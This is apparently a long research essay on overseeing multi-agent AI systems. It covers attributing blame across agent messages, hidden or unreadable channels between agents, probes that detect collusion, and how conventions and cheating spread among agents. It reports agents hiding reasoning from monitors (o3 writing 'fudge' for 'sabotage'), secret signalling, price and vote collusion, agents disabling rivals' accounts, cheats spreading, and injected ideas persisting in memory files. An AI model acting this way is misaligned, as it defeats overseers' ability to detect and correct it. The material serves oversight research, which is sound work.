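Testing one change at a time fails when two causes back each other up. Suppose two agents each tell a planning agent that Northgate can make 40,000 cables a month, when the true figure is 4,000. The overseer runs the planning agent a hundred times with each combination of messages and gets these (invented) results:

| Messages the planning agent receives | Approvals in 100 runs |
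|---|---|
| Both | 90 |
| Only the first agent's | 88 |
| Only the second agent's | 88 |
| Neither | 10 |

Blocking either message alone lowers approvals by 2 points, which could easily be chance, but blocking both lowers them by 80 points. An overseer who tested the messages one at a time would clear both agents.

To divide the 80 points between the messages, the overseer can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Start with no messages, add them one at a time, and note how much each addition changes the result. Then average over every possible order:

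φᵢ = average over all orders of [*v*(messages before *i*, and *i*) − *v*(messages before *i*)]

Here *v* is the chance of approval with a given set of messages. If the first agent's message comes before the second's, it raises that chance from 10% to 88%, or 78 points. If it comes after, it raises the chance from 88% to 90%, or 2 points. The average is 40 points. The second agent's message also gets 40, so the two shares add up to the full 80-point increase.

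*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this average to the steps of an agent's run and tests it on the opposite case, an artificial system that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step alone prevents the failure, so testing one step at a time makes each look fully responsible. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third.

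The two messages get equal shares whether either one is enough to cause the outcome or both are necessary. To prevent a repeat, an overseer has to stop both messages if either is enough, but she can stop whichever is easier if both are necessary. She should therefore keep the table of combinations as well as the shares.

The number of combinations grows quickly. With *n* messages, there are *n* ways to block one, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways to block a pair, and 2ⁿ possible sets. Twenty messages give 20 single tests, 190 pairs and 1,048,576 sets, each of which needs several runs. Li and colleagues tested only single routes for this reason. Shah samples random orders up to a fixed limit. Sampling 200 orders of 20 messages requires about 4,000 sets instead of a million, but introduces some sampling error.

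Reading the trace first can avoid most of this work. Two agents that report the same unusual figure probably got it from the same place. If the overseer finds that both took it from Northgate's website, she can replace the figure at its source and rerun everything that followed, which tests both messages at once. She can also group messages that make the same claim and block each group together. This works less well when agents put a claim in their own words, or when two copies of a model make the same mistake independently.

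### When a run can't be repeated

Every test of this kind assumes that the overseer can recreate the original situation, but a model's answers are partly random. Shah explains that hosted models can give different answers even at the setting meant to remove this randomness, because their arithmetic depends on which other requests the provider processes at the same time. A model running alone on a local machine, with a fixed starting point for its random numbers, can reproduce its answers exactly. With a hosted model, the overseer has to compare success rates over many runs.

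Randomness can also lead the overseer to blame the wrong step. If an agent redoes its third step, it will redo every later step too, and the error may have been in one of those. Shah's solution is to redo each step in turn and blame the latest one that still measurably changes the outcome. In one of Shah's examples, a customer's message tricks a support agent into giving a refund. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision made in the step before, so the method points to the decision.

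A saved state may also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files didn't record the original's position in its sequence of random numbers, so tools failed at different points in the copies. Saving that position made all 24 match. The experiment used a scripted program instead of a language model, and the final result never changed, so it doesn't show how often such gaps mislead anyone in practice. But comparing copies only with one another can miss an error they all share, so an overseer should also compare them with the original run.

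The outside world is harder to restore. By the time the manager investigates, Northgate may have changed its website, and rerunning the approval agent with live tools might order another 30,000 cables. She can give the agents recorded tool results instead, but these cover only the calls they made the first time. Shah excludes tools with real side effects from the method.

Correcting an agent's messages in a replay also doesn't undo what the agent did to shared files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test called ChainSWE, in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they started from the code left by earlier fixes. To measure the whole effect of an early mistake, the overseer has to restart from before it happened or repair the files too.

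In all these experiments, one party controlled every agent. If Northgate's low quote came from an agent that Northgate controlled, the bicycle manufacturer could still change the quote and rerun its own pricing agent to see how the quote affected its decision. But it couldn't test why Northgate's agent quoted so low. It would have to ask Northgate to run that test and trust the answer, and Northgate may have switched to a different model since then. A full record of the negotiation would help only until the manufacturer's agent wrote something new in the replay. Northgate's recorded replies would then no longer fit, and only Northgate could produce new ones.

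## Influence that leaves no readable record

An overseer who wants to replay a run needs a trace of what passed between the agents, and must understand it to know what to change. Even a company that owns all its agents may not have a trace that people can read. This weakens the argument for doing without a full explanation of the models, because that argument depends on overseers being able to read the relevant messages.

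### Four ways a record can fail

An unlogged channel is a route between agents that the operator's software doesn't record, usually because nobody expected agents to use it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes one from the UK AI Security Institute's security tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Copies of the model in different test runs coordinated through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Someone reading one run's log might see an agent open a repository without realising that another agent had written its contents. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in July 2026 was also an unlogged channel.

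Shorthand is text that the log contains in full but that people can't follow without knowing the agents' conventions. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 consistently wrote "fudge" in its reasoning text when it meant "sabotage". An overseer searching the log for "sabotage" would have found nothing.

A stated reason is unfaithful if it differs from what caused the choice. Suppose the pricing agent writes that it accepted Northgate's quote because of the low price, but in reruns it rejects the same quote when the search agent's note is missing. The log contains both the note and the decision, but a reader who relies on the agent's explanation would not see that the note influenced the decision.

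Agents can also send each other vectors, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text internally, without first turning them into words as they normally would. This is called latent communication. Some systems send the key-value cache, which holds the numbers a model has stored about the text it has processed so far. Developers hope this preserves information that is lost when a model chooses particular words. An operator can log every number and still be unable to tell what the message means.

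More logging would fix an unlogged channel, but it wouldn't help with the other three problems.

### Efficient conventions

The "legibility collapse" that Reid and colleagues warn of reflects a point they take from Schroeder de Witt's *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), that conventions which help agents coordinate efficiently also make their coordination harder for people to read. This can happen without any agent hiding anything, because agents reuse a format that works whether or not a person could follow it.

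*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the speed of human language at tens of bits per second, a limit that machines don't share. It cites a 2025 demonstration in which two agents each detected that the other was a machine and switched to a protocol made of sounds. This was faster, but a bystander could no longer follow the conversation. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), the protocols that agents develop themselves tend to be sparse and highly compressed, and they are still difficult to translate into natural language.

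The evidence from language models is weaker. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), researchers told models from four families to signal to each other with numbers while playing four standard games. Models from all four families settled on small sets of numbers tied to the games' payoffs, and repetition strengthened these habits. But the effect on cooperation varied by model, and the results don't establish that the agents shared a code. Because the agents were told to use numbers, the experiment also doesn't show that they would have started doing so on their own.

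The conventions on the July 2026 message board were fairly readable. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes agents managing shared resources with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. They also put "zz" in front of some messages, which only moved them to the top of a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order, though it looks like a code. Language models learn from human writing, so they already have a language that people can read. They seem most likely to drift away from it where developers train agents together and reward only the team's results.

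*Verifiable Semantics* proposes testing agents on shared events and letting them use only terms that they apply in nearly the same way. This reduced disagreement by 51% in fine-tuned language models and by 72% to 96% in simulations. But the test only checks whether the agents understand one another, so they could pass it with a vocabulary that no person understands.

### Penalising what a monitor reads

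If a monitor catches agents writing about a forbidden plan, developers may want to penalise such text in training. But an agent can avoid the penalty equally well by giving up the plan or by carrying it out without mentioning it.

There is some evidence that AI agents influence one another in ways that leave no readable record. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that models can start hiding information in ordinary-looking text during fine-tuning, for instance when they are penalised for what a monitor reads in their reasoning. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which badly chosen training rewards led agents to develop simple hidden signals without anyone asking for them. Paraphrasing the agents' messages didn't always remove the signals.

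These results concern training. Reading a trace without training on the outcome doesn't create the same incentive, so developers can use a monitor to find problems as long as they don't train agents to satisfy it. Even then, an operator who keeps the agents that pass the monitor and replaces the rest may slowly select for agents that hide things well. It is also unclear whether the usual training of reasoning models makes their reasoning text more or less faithful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats this text as a valuable but imperfect view of how agents decide, to be combined with other kinds of monitoring that fail in different ways.

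### Swapping messages that nobody can read

An overseer can find out whether a vector message influences an agent without translating it. In July 2026, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, did this by changing the message and holding everything else about the receiving agent fixed. They used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in a system that passes a key-value cache to the agent giving the final answer. For each question, the receiver got one of four things:

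- the sender's message about that question
- the sender's message about a different question from the same test, of similar length
- a message that the receiver had produced itself, with the same amount of computation
- no message.

The comparison splits the total effect of the channel into two parts:

total effect = (score with another question's message − score with no message) + (score with the right message − score with another question's message)

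The first bracket is the effect of getting any message at all, and the second is the effect of its content. The table gives both in percentage points. Rows may not add up because of rounding.

| Test | Model | Total effect | Effect of any message | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 4B | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| GSM8K | 8B | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 4B | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
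| MATH-500 | 8B | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 4B | −0.6 | −3.0 | +2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |

On GSM8K, the message's content helped the 4B model, but receiving a message at all did slightly more harm than the content did good. Comparing only the model's scores with and without the channel would therefore suggest that the channel did almost nothing. On MATH-500, most of the improvement came even when the message was about the wrong question, perhaps because of the extra computation. An overseer who could translate those messages would find little in them to explain that part of the improvement.

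In Zhang and Emu's results, the margin of error for the content effect excludes zero in only two of the six cases, both with the 4B model on maths. The channel therefore carried useful content in those two cases, but the other four are unclear. The samples were small, with 40 to 100 questions each, so the 8B model's 10-point gain on MATH-500 amounts to four questions out of 40.

Useful content in a message also doesn't prove that a second agent was needed. On GSM8K, the 4B receiver did about as well with a message it had produced itself as with the sender's.

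*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, October 2026) found much larger content effects. A diffusion language model starts with masked text and revises the whole answer over several steps, instead of writing it word by word. The researchers trained a small add-on that compresses the sender's unfinished state into four vectors and feeds them to the receiver. In each task, the sender had information that the receiver lacked. The table shows how often the receiver answered correctly.

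| Task | No message | Message from another example | Right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of facts split between two agents | 8.6% | 9.3% | 72.9% |
| Finding a code when one agent knows the slot and the other has the table | 9.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Science questions with one supporting fact per agent | 72.6% | 46.8% | 80.8% |

The messages' content clearly mattered in all three tasks, and in two of them a wrong message was worse than none. The researchers also changed single facts on the sender's side. In the code task, when they changed an entry in the table, the receiver gave the new code every time. An overseer can use this kind of test to learn which fact a message conveys without decoding it, but she first has to guess which fact to change.

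The number of exchanges was a poor guide to their effect. On the science questions, one exchange just before the final answer gave 87.8% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for four exchanges spread over the process. In the code task, a single late exchange was nearly useless (10.8%), because one agent had to ask for a slot before the other could look up the code.

These large effects don't show that agents would invent such a channel by themselves. Gazzaev and colleagues trained the add-on separately for each task, and early attempts to reuse it on a different task brought no detectable benefit.

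### Looking for coalitions inside the models

Swapping messages works only if the overseer knows which channel to test. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, instead look for groups of agents whose internal states are related, whatever the channel. They call such a group a coalition. An agent's hidden state is the set of numbers inside its model as it processes an input. For each pair of agents, the method estimates the mutual information between their hidden states:

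*I*(X; Y) = *H*(X) + *H*(Y) − *H*(X, Y)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If knowing one agent's state tells an observer nothing about the other's, the mutual information is zero.

The pairs form a graph in which agents are points and mutual information is the strength of the link between them. The method then looks for the best place to split the graph into two groups, A and B, by making this quantity small:

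cut(A, B) / vol(A) + cut(A, B) / vol(B)

Here cut(A, B) is the total strength of the links between the groups, and a group's vol is the sum of its members' total link strengths. Dividing by vol discourages splits that only separate one weakly connected agent from the rest. Checking every possible split would take too long for a large system, so the researchers use an approximation from linear algebra that gives each agent a positive or negative number and splits the agents by sign.

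In an invented example, agents 1 and 2 have a link of 0.8, agents 3 and 4 have a link of 0.6, and every other link is 0.1. Splitting the agents into 1 and 2 against 3 and 4 cuts four links with a total strength of 0.4. The groups' volumes are 2.0 and 1.6, so the score is 0.4/2.0 + 0.4/1.6 = 0.45. Separating agent 4 from the rest scores 1.29, and putting 1 and 3 against 2 and 4 scores 1.78. The method picks the first split because it has the lowest score. The average link within its groups is seven times as strong as the average link between them, which suggests a real boundary. A ratio near 1 would mean the split is arbitrary.

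Berg and colleagues first tested the method on 12 small trained agents that didn't use language. The agents were in three groups of four, each made up of two pairs, and were rewarded for choosing the same action as their partners. The first split of the agents' hidden states cleanly separated one group from the other two in four of five runs, and further splits recovered all six pairs in every run. When two agents changed groups during training, rewards dipped only briefly, but the splits followed the new groups in all five runs.

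As a control, the researchers separately trained 12 agents, each to imitate one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time, although none had affected another. Sorting them by behaviour therefore produced three false coalitions. The hidden states showed no meaningful boundary (a ratio of 1.01) when each agent got its own random input, but false groups appeared there too when all the agents got the same input.

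That last result casts doubt on the main test. In the game, the agents sent one another no messages, and members of a group received the same target as part of their input, so their hidden states would have shared information even if no agent had influenced another. An agent that changed groups presumably began to receive its new group's target, which could explain why the splits followed the move. The shared rewards may have added some real coupling during training, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of the shared input.

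The second test used a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, but no interacting agents. The model read sentences about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and the researchers treated its hidden states at the four names as if they were four agents. When the sentences described two teams, the method found those teams in all five runs. When they described one team of four, the method's split matched the two-team division in only one run, about as often as chance. When the text named Alice and Bob as a team but described Alice working closely with Carol, the split followed the team names. It followed the working relationship only when the researchers removed the team names. In a real system, the roles written in the agents' instructions could hide which agents actually work together.

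The method also can't show which agent influenced which, because mutual information is the same in both directions. Berg and colleagues recommend it for flagging groups for a closer look, and say it can't establish collusion or intent.

### Probes for collusion

Rose and colleagues looked for a more specific sign. Like Vaid, they trained a probe on models' internal activity. It gives each agent a score for how much its activity resembles that of a colluding agent. They then combined the scores of everyone in the group. One method takes the highest score. Another ranks four agents by score and compares the top two with the bottom two:

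split = (highest + second highest)/2 − (third + lowest)/2

This method suits a group with two colluders, but an overseer would rarely know how many to expect. Three other methods used more of the distribution of scores or the internal activity itself.

The training data came from 50 scenarios in which four agents discussed a decision and voted. In half the runs, some agents first agreed in a private channel to steer the vote toward a worse option. The researchers then tested the probes, without retraining, on two new sets of runs. The first set had six different kinds of task, including sabotaging a code review and slanting the news. In the second, agents played blackjack, and one player secretly signalled the card count to another through normal table talk.

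The accuracy measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the blackjack games, the best method reached 0.99 or 1.00 on each of the four models tested. Claude models that read only the transcripts couldn't tell colluding games from honest ones without examples. After seeing examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet identified 11 of the 20 colluding games.

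But the best method differed between models and tasks, and an overseer wouldn't know in advance which to use. The results on the other six tasks were also much weaker at the low false-alarm rate a working monitor needs. With Llama-3.1-70B and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs. If one conversation in 1,000 involved collusion, a monitor with these rates would raise about 1,037 alarms in 100,000 conversations, and only 38 would be real. The 1% is a rough figure, since this set had only 36 honest runs.

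The colluders had instructions to collude, so the probes may partly detect the instructions. Rose and colleagues therefore tried a setting from other researchers in which agents had no such instructions. Two agents checked each other's work, but a bug kept them from sending enough of it for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion. The best probe method scored 0.73, and three of the five did no better than chance.

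An AI judge found that the agents mentioned coordinating in only 2 of the 229 rounds. This could mean that reading their explanations misses nearly all collusion. But Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have judged the work badly and so had no coordination to mention.

The researchers would have preferred to count behaviour as collusion only if removing a message would have stopped it. Overseers can't always rerun a system to test this, so the researchers instead counted cases where agents had communicated and then acted harmfully. A correct alarm from these probes therefore doesn't show that one agent influenced another.

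### Who can use these methods

Berg's and Rose's methods both need access to the models' internal activity. A company that runs open-weight models on its own machines can record that activity, but one that rents a model through the internet usually gets only text and would have to ask the provider for it. Comparing the internal activity of agents that belong to different companies would require access to all of them.

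Probes also need examples of the behaviour they should detect, and the results from agents that weren't told to collude suggest that examples produced by instruction are only a partial substitute. Looking for mutual information doesn't require examples, but it can flag agents that merely read the same document. Swapping messages avoids both problems and tests influence directly, but only on a channel the overseer already knows about and can alter. An operator with full access could use the first two methods to choose which agents to examine and then swap messages between them.

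Operators can also require agents to attach a readable summary whenever they hand over work in a form people can't follow. Reid and colleagues suggest this, but warn that the summary may not match the agent's real reasoning. An operator could check by swapping the vectors while keeping the summary fixed. If the receiver's decision changes, something the summary doesn't account for is influencing it.

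## How shared patterns form and harden

Swapping out a message shows how one agent affected another on one occasion. After thousands of exchanges, a group may share a habit that no single message explains, such as a preferred file format, a usual price or a way around a test. Researchers study these habits mostly in small games, because there they can run the same group hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

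### What makes a pattern emergent

To test whether a pattern is emergent, an experimenter can measure agents alone, predict what a group of them would do if they had no effect on one another, and then run the group. The pattern is emergent if the prediction fails. People often use the word more loosely, for patterns that merely surprised them.

Flint and colleagues made this comparison in their two-word game. Some groups reversed the preference of lone agents, some strengthened it, and some developed a preference that lone agents lacked. When the words were "her" and "his", lone agents had nearly the same preferences across four models, but groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

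Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a test that needs only a record of the group over time. It measures whether the state of the whole group predicts the group's future better than the separate agents do:

Ψ = *I*(*V* now; *V* later) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* later)

*V* is some feature of the whole group, *X*ₖ is what agent *k* does, and *I* is mutual information. A positive Ψ indicates emergence.

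Suppose two agents each choose A or B every day, seemingly at random. In half of all runs their choices always match, and in the other half they always differ. An observer who knows whether they match today gains one bit of information about whether they will match tomorrow, but gains none from either agent's choice alone. Ψ is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Now suppose two copies of a model both choose A every day in half of the runs, and both choose B every day in the rest. The group's choice today again provides one bit about tomorrow's, but so does each agent's, so Ψ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

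*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used this test on groups of ten agents whose guesses had to add up to a hidden number. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted alike, they would overshoot together. The groups' data scored higher than shuffled versions of the same data, so the groups had some structure beyond the individual agents. But only agents told to think about what the others might do combined different roles with a shared aim, so a group can pass the test and still coordinate badly.

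The test can also miss a convention that all the agents follow, because identical behaviour lowers the score. An overseer should compare lone agents with groups directly to find out whether testing agents one at a time was enough.

### The naming game

Much of the evidence on shared conventions comes from the naming game, which researchers first used with simple programs and with people. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play it in groups of 24, with ten letters as the possible names. Each turn has four steps:

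1. The experimenter picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees the permitted names in random order, along with its last five encounters: what it chose, what its partner chose, and the points it got.
3. Each agent chooses a name without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. The result goes into their memories.

Each agent's instructions mention only one partner, and nobody rewards the group for agreeing. Early encounters mostly fail. Agents then repeat names that worked, a few names spread, and one takes over. With three of the four models, the whole group used a single name by about round 15. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

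All the names were equally good, but groups chose some far more often than others. To find out why, the researchers followed Llama 3.1 agents through a game with only two names, Q and M. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time when their memory was empty and 48.7% of the time in their second encounter, neither of which differs reliably from half. By the third encounter, M's share was 56.3%, and later encounters reinforced this advantage.

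The advantage came from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. The agents were therefore biased, but a test with an empty memory couldn't detect it. Flint and colleagues showed in simulations that a full record of how single agents respond to every memory can predict such group outcomes. Whether a pattern counts as emergent therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has tested the agents alone. An overseer could find this bias in one agent, but only by giving it the kinds of memories that a group produces.

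### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a group has settled on a name, an experimenter can add agents that always use a different one. The critical mass is the smallest share of these agents that makes the whole group switch. For people, most estimates lie between 20% and 30%. Flint Ashery and colleagues found values from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, depending on the model and on which name the group had adopted. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name even when no such agents were added.

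Any agent could meet any other in those groups. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, limited who could meet whom. They used responses that Flint and colleagues had recorded from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents choosing between two words. They compared four networks. In the first, every agent could meet every other, and in the second, each could meet exactly four others, its neighbours. In the other two, some agents had more neighbours than others, and one of these networks was much more uneven. In that network, half of the agents had four or five neighbours, while the best-connected 2.5%, the hubs, had between 36 and 100.

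The shape of the network sometimes determined which word the agents settled on. With GPT-4o's responses, they settled on "tall" over "short" in at least 99.5% of runs when every agent could meet every other, but on "short" in at least 94.5% of runs when each had four neighbours. The agents were the same in both cases, so no test of a single agent could have revealed the difference. Such reversals occurred in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

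The position of the unyielding agents mattered much more consistently. The table shows the median critical mass for 10,000 agents in the two uneven networks.

| Position of the unyielding agents | Most uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% (260 agents) | 6.4% (640) |
| Random agents | 16.0% (1,600) | 12.8% (1,280) |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% (3,490) | 15.4% (1,540) |

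Suppose an overseer of 10,000 agents learns that 300 of them keep insisting on a different convention, but has no map of who talks to whom. In the most uneven network, those 300 would typically be enough to change the convention the others use if they were the hubs. If they were the least-connected agents, they would be less than a tenth of the number needed. A random sample of 100 agents would contain about three of them in either case, so it wouldn't show the overseer which case applied.

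Counting each agent's conversations might be an easier substitute for the map. If the experimenter picks pairs by choosing a link at random, an agent with 50 neighbours plays ten times as often as one with five. The 260 best-connected agents would then fill about the same share of places in encounters (16% to 17%) as 1,600 random agents or the 3,490 least-connected agents. This close match may be partly luck, since the medians cover many models and words, but it suggests that hubs have power in this game mainly because they play often. Outside the game, the count would be less reliable, because agents that write a lot, like the busiest commenters on Moltbook, may get few replies.

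The medians also make poor safety limits. The average critical mass at the hubs of the most uneven network was 9.0%, more than three times the median, so some conventions were much harder to overturn than the typical one. Across all the simulations, some conventions collapsed with no unyielding agents, and a few gave way only when every agent was unyielding.

Operators may also overestimate how stable a group is if they test it with everyone able to meet everyone. In a group running on Phi-4, the median critical mass of randomly placed agents needed to overturn the preferred word was 28.8% when everyone could meet everyone and 12.8% when each agent had four neighbours. With Llama, it was higher with four neighbours, at 30.7% compared with 23.7%.

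Unyielding agents may also move around a network. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated this movement among simple agents that copy the majority around them. In most settings the unyielding minority eventually converted everyone, so its size affected how long the change took more than whether it happened. These agents were not language models, but the result is a reason to be careful with thresholds measured over a short period.

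### Patterns that outlast their cause

A shared pattern hardens when it becomes able to persist without its original cause. Researchers can test for this by removing the cause and checking whether the pattern stays. They can also measure how much effort it takes to reverse the pattern and whether that effort grows over time.

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether a group of agents keeps an opinion after the agents that pushed it there are gone. Each of 50 agents held one of two opinions. One agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose again, with no memory of earlier turns. The researchers added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On a question about gender and biological sex, 35 stubborn agents moved a group running on Gemma 3 27B to the opinion that the model disfavours, and the group stayed there after the stubborn agents were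 removed. On renewable energy, which the model strongly favours, the group returned to its original opinion even after 225 stubborn agents had been added and removed.

A formula from the physics of magnets explains the difference. The chance that an agent chooses opinion A is

*P*(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B, β is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own preference for A. Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. An agent facing an evenly divided group then chooses A 60% of the time, but a large group can settle in either of two stable states, one with about 99% of agents holding A and the other with 3% or 4%. If stubborn agents push support for A below about 40% and then leave, the remaining agents complete the shift to B on their own. If *h* is 0.3, the stable state with most agents holding B disappears, and the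 group always returns to A.

Groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the 100 opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, and on about 30% with GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group "misaligned", meaning only that it opposes the model's own preference, which may be on a pair such as cats and dogs.

They also measured how hard it was to reverse the group's opinion by gradually replacing stubborn agents on one side with stubborn agents on the other, and then going back. The group switched at a different point in each direction, and the gap between the two points shows how strongly it held on to its current opinion. But they allowed only 50 steps between changes. If each step updated one agent, as elsewhere in the experiment, an agent had on average one chance to react to each change. Some of the gap could then be a delay in updating, so the removal test is better evidence.

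No agent in that experiment remembered anything, and the pattern survived only in the current list of opinions. Agents that keep files can preserve a pattern even when their context windows are wiped. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents share a coding project and told one to use private messages to spread an idea, such as devotion to whales. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 set up a project to preserve whale sounds and recorded it in their memory files. An operator who shut down the first agent would still have to find and clean those files.

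A brief warning in the agents' instructions almost entirely prevented this kind of spread, and harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. A belief in AI supremacy took hold in Gemini 3 Flash but not in GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had used another model to rewrite the first agent's instructions over many generations until the idea spread well. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

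### Does cheating harden?

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with methods and predictions fixed in advance, on six commercial models and 20,111 agents. To test whether the habit of copying accepted cheats lasted, Vaid gave agents a second problem and an empty team file. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first file had also been empty.

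The agents solved both problems in one conversation, so the first cheat was still in their context windows when they reached the second problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the carry-over disappeared without the conversation, which suggests that the habit still depended on having the earlier cheat in context and had not yet hardened.

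Stronger evidence comes from how hard it was to stop the cheating. When the shared file showed the cheat without a label, 20% of agents cheated after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat. When the file marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated after the same warning. Overseers should therefore warn the team before the system accepts the bad work.

Vaid's networks of 256 agents show that cheating can spread without any acceptance label. In each network, Vaid planted one agent to cheat in every round and 64 to work honestly. On one problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On a different problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Each agent worked on only one problem, so the results show that cheating spread on one task and not on another, rather than that a habit faded. The planted cheater also never stopped cheating,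 so the networks can't show whether the pattern would have continued without it.

### Small habits that add up

A group can fail without any agent copying another, because agents that share a model and have similar instructions tend to act alike. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

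One agent asking that often would probably do little harm, and its log would show only repeated requests. If a lone agent would have asked just as often, an overseer could have predicted the jam by multiplying its request rate by the number of agents. But if the agents asked more often because others were crowding them out, the overseer could have found this only by testing a group.

In a pricing game, three to eight agents with identical costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With no way to send messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts both as collusion, but a search of the agents' messages would find nothing in the second case. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because competition could also drive every price down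 to cost. An overseer would therefore have to compare the prices with the costs.

Anthropic also asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs. Such a script can keep the conflict going after the agent that wrote it has moved on. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

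### Toy games and shared training

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the naming game is weaker evidence of emergent behavior than it seems. Its code keeps the last name that matched, which makes another match on that name more likely. Models may also know such games from their training data and reproduce the usual result. When Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules, most recognised a coordination game and said the best move after a success was to repeat it.

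Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argued in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this knowledge wouldn't produce agreement across a group. Every model they asked answered that it was playing against one partner. If agents always kept the first name that worked, different pairs would settle on different names. Memorisation also wouldn't explain why unbiased agents end up favouring one name, or why a group that already agrees gives in to a minority.

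The reply is convincing on that last point, since the textbook advice would be to keep the established name. The origin of the behaviour also matters less to an overseer than to a sociologist, because the operator has to deal with a harmful convention even if agents adopted it after reading about conventions. But a model that recognises a game may behave differently in ordinary work, so the objection limits how far the results apply.

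Agents don't need points to reach agreement. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes another experiment by De Marzo's group, in which agents with no reward and no memory chose between two meaningless options. Most models still drifted toward the majority. The largest group that could agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could agree even in a group of 1,000, the largest size tested. However, the agents in this experiment saw everyone's choices and had no other information. An agent with evidence about its task has more reason to resist a majority.

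Copies of a model can also agree because they share the same training, without having influenced one another. Yang's work on coupling gain can separate shared training from influence by starting groups from different average opinions. The experiments on hardening and network shape also help. With the model unchanged, De Marzo's groups ended with different opinions depending on whether stubborn agents had once been present, and Passaro's did so depending on which agents could meet. Shared training alone can't explain those differences. But nearly all of these groups ran on a single model, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies.

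## Watching for patterns while they can still be changed

In Vaid's experiments, warnings worked far better against a cheat that the system had not marked as accepted. An overseer who notices a pattern early may be able to stop it with a single message, so researchers have begun to look for signs that a pattern is forming.

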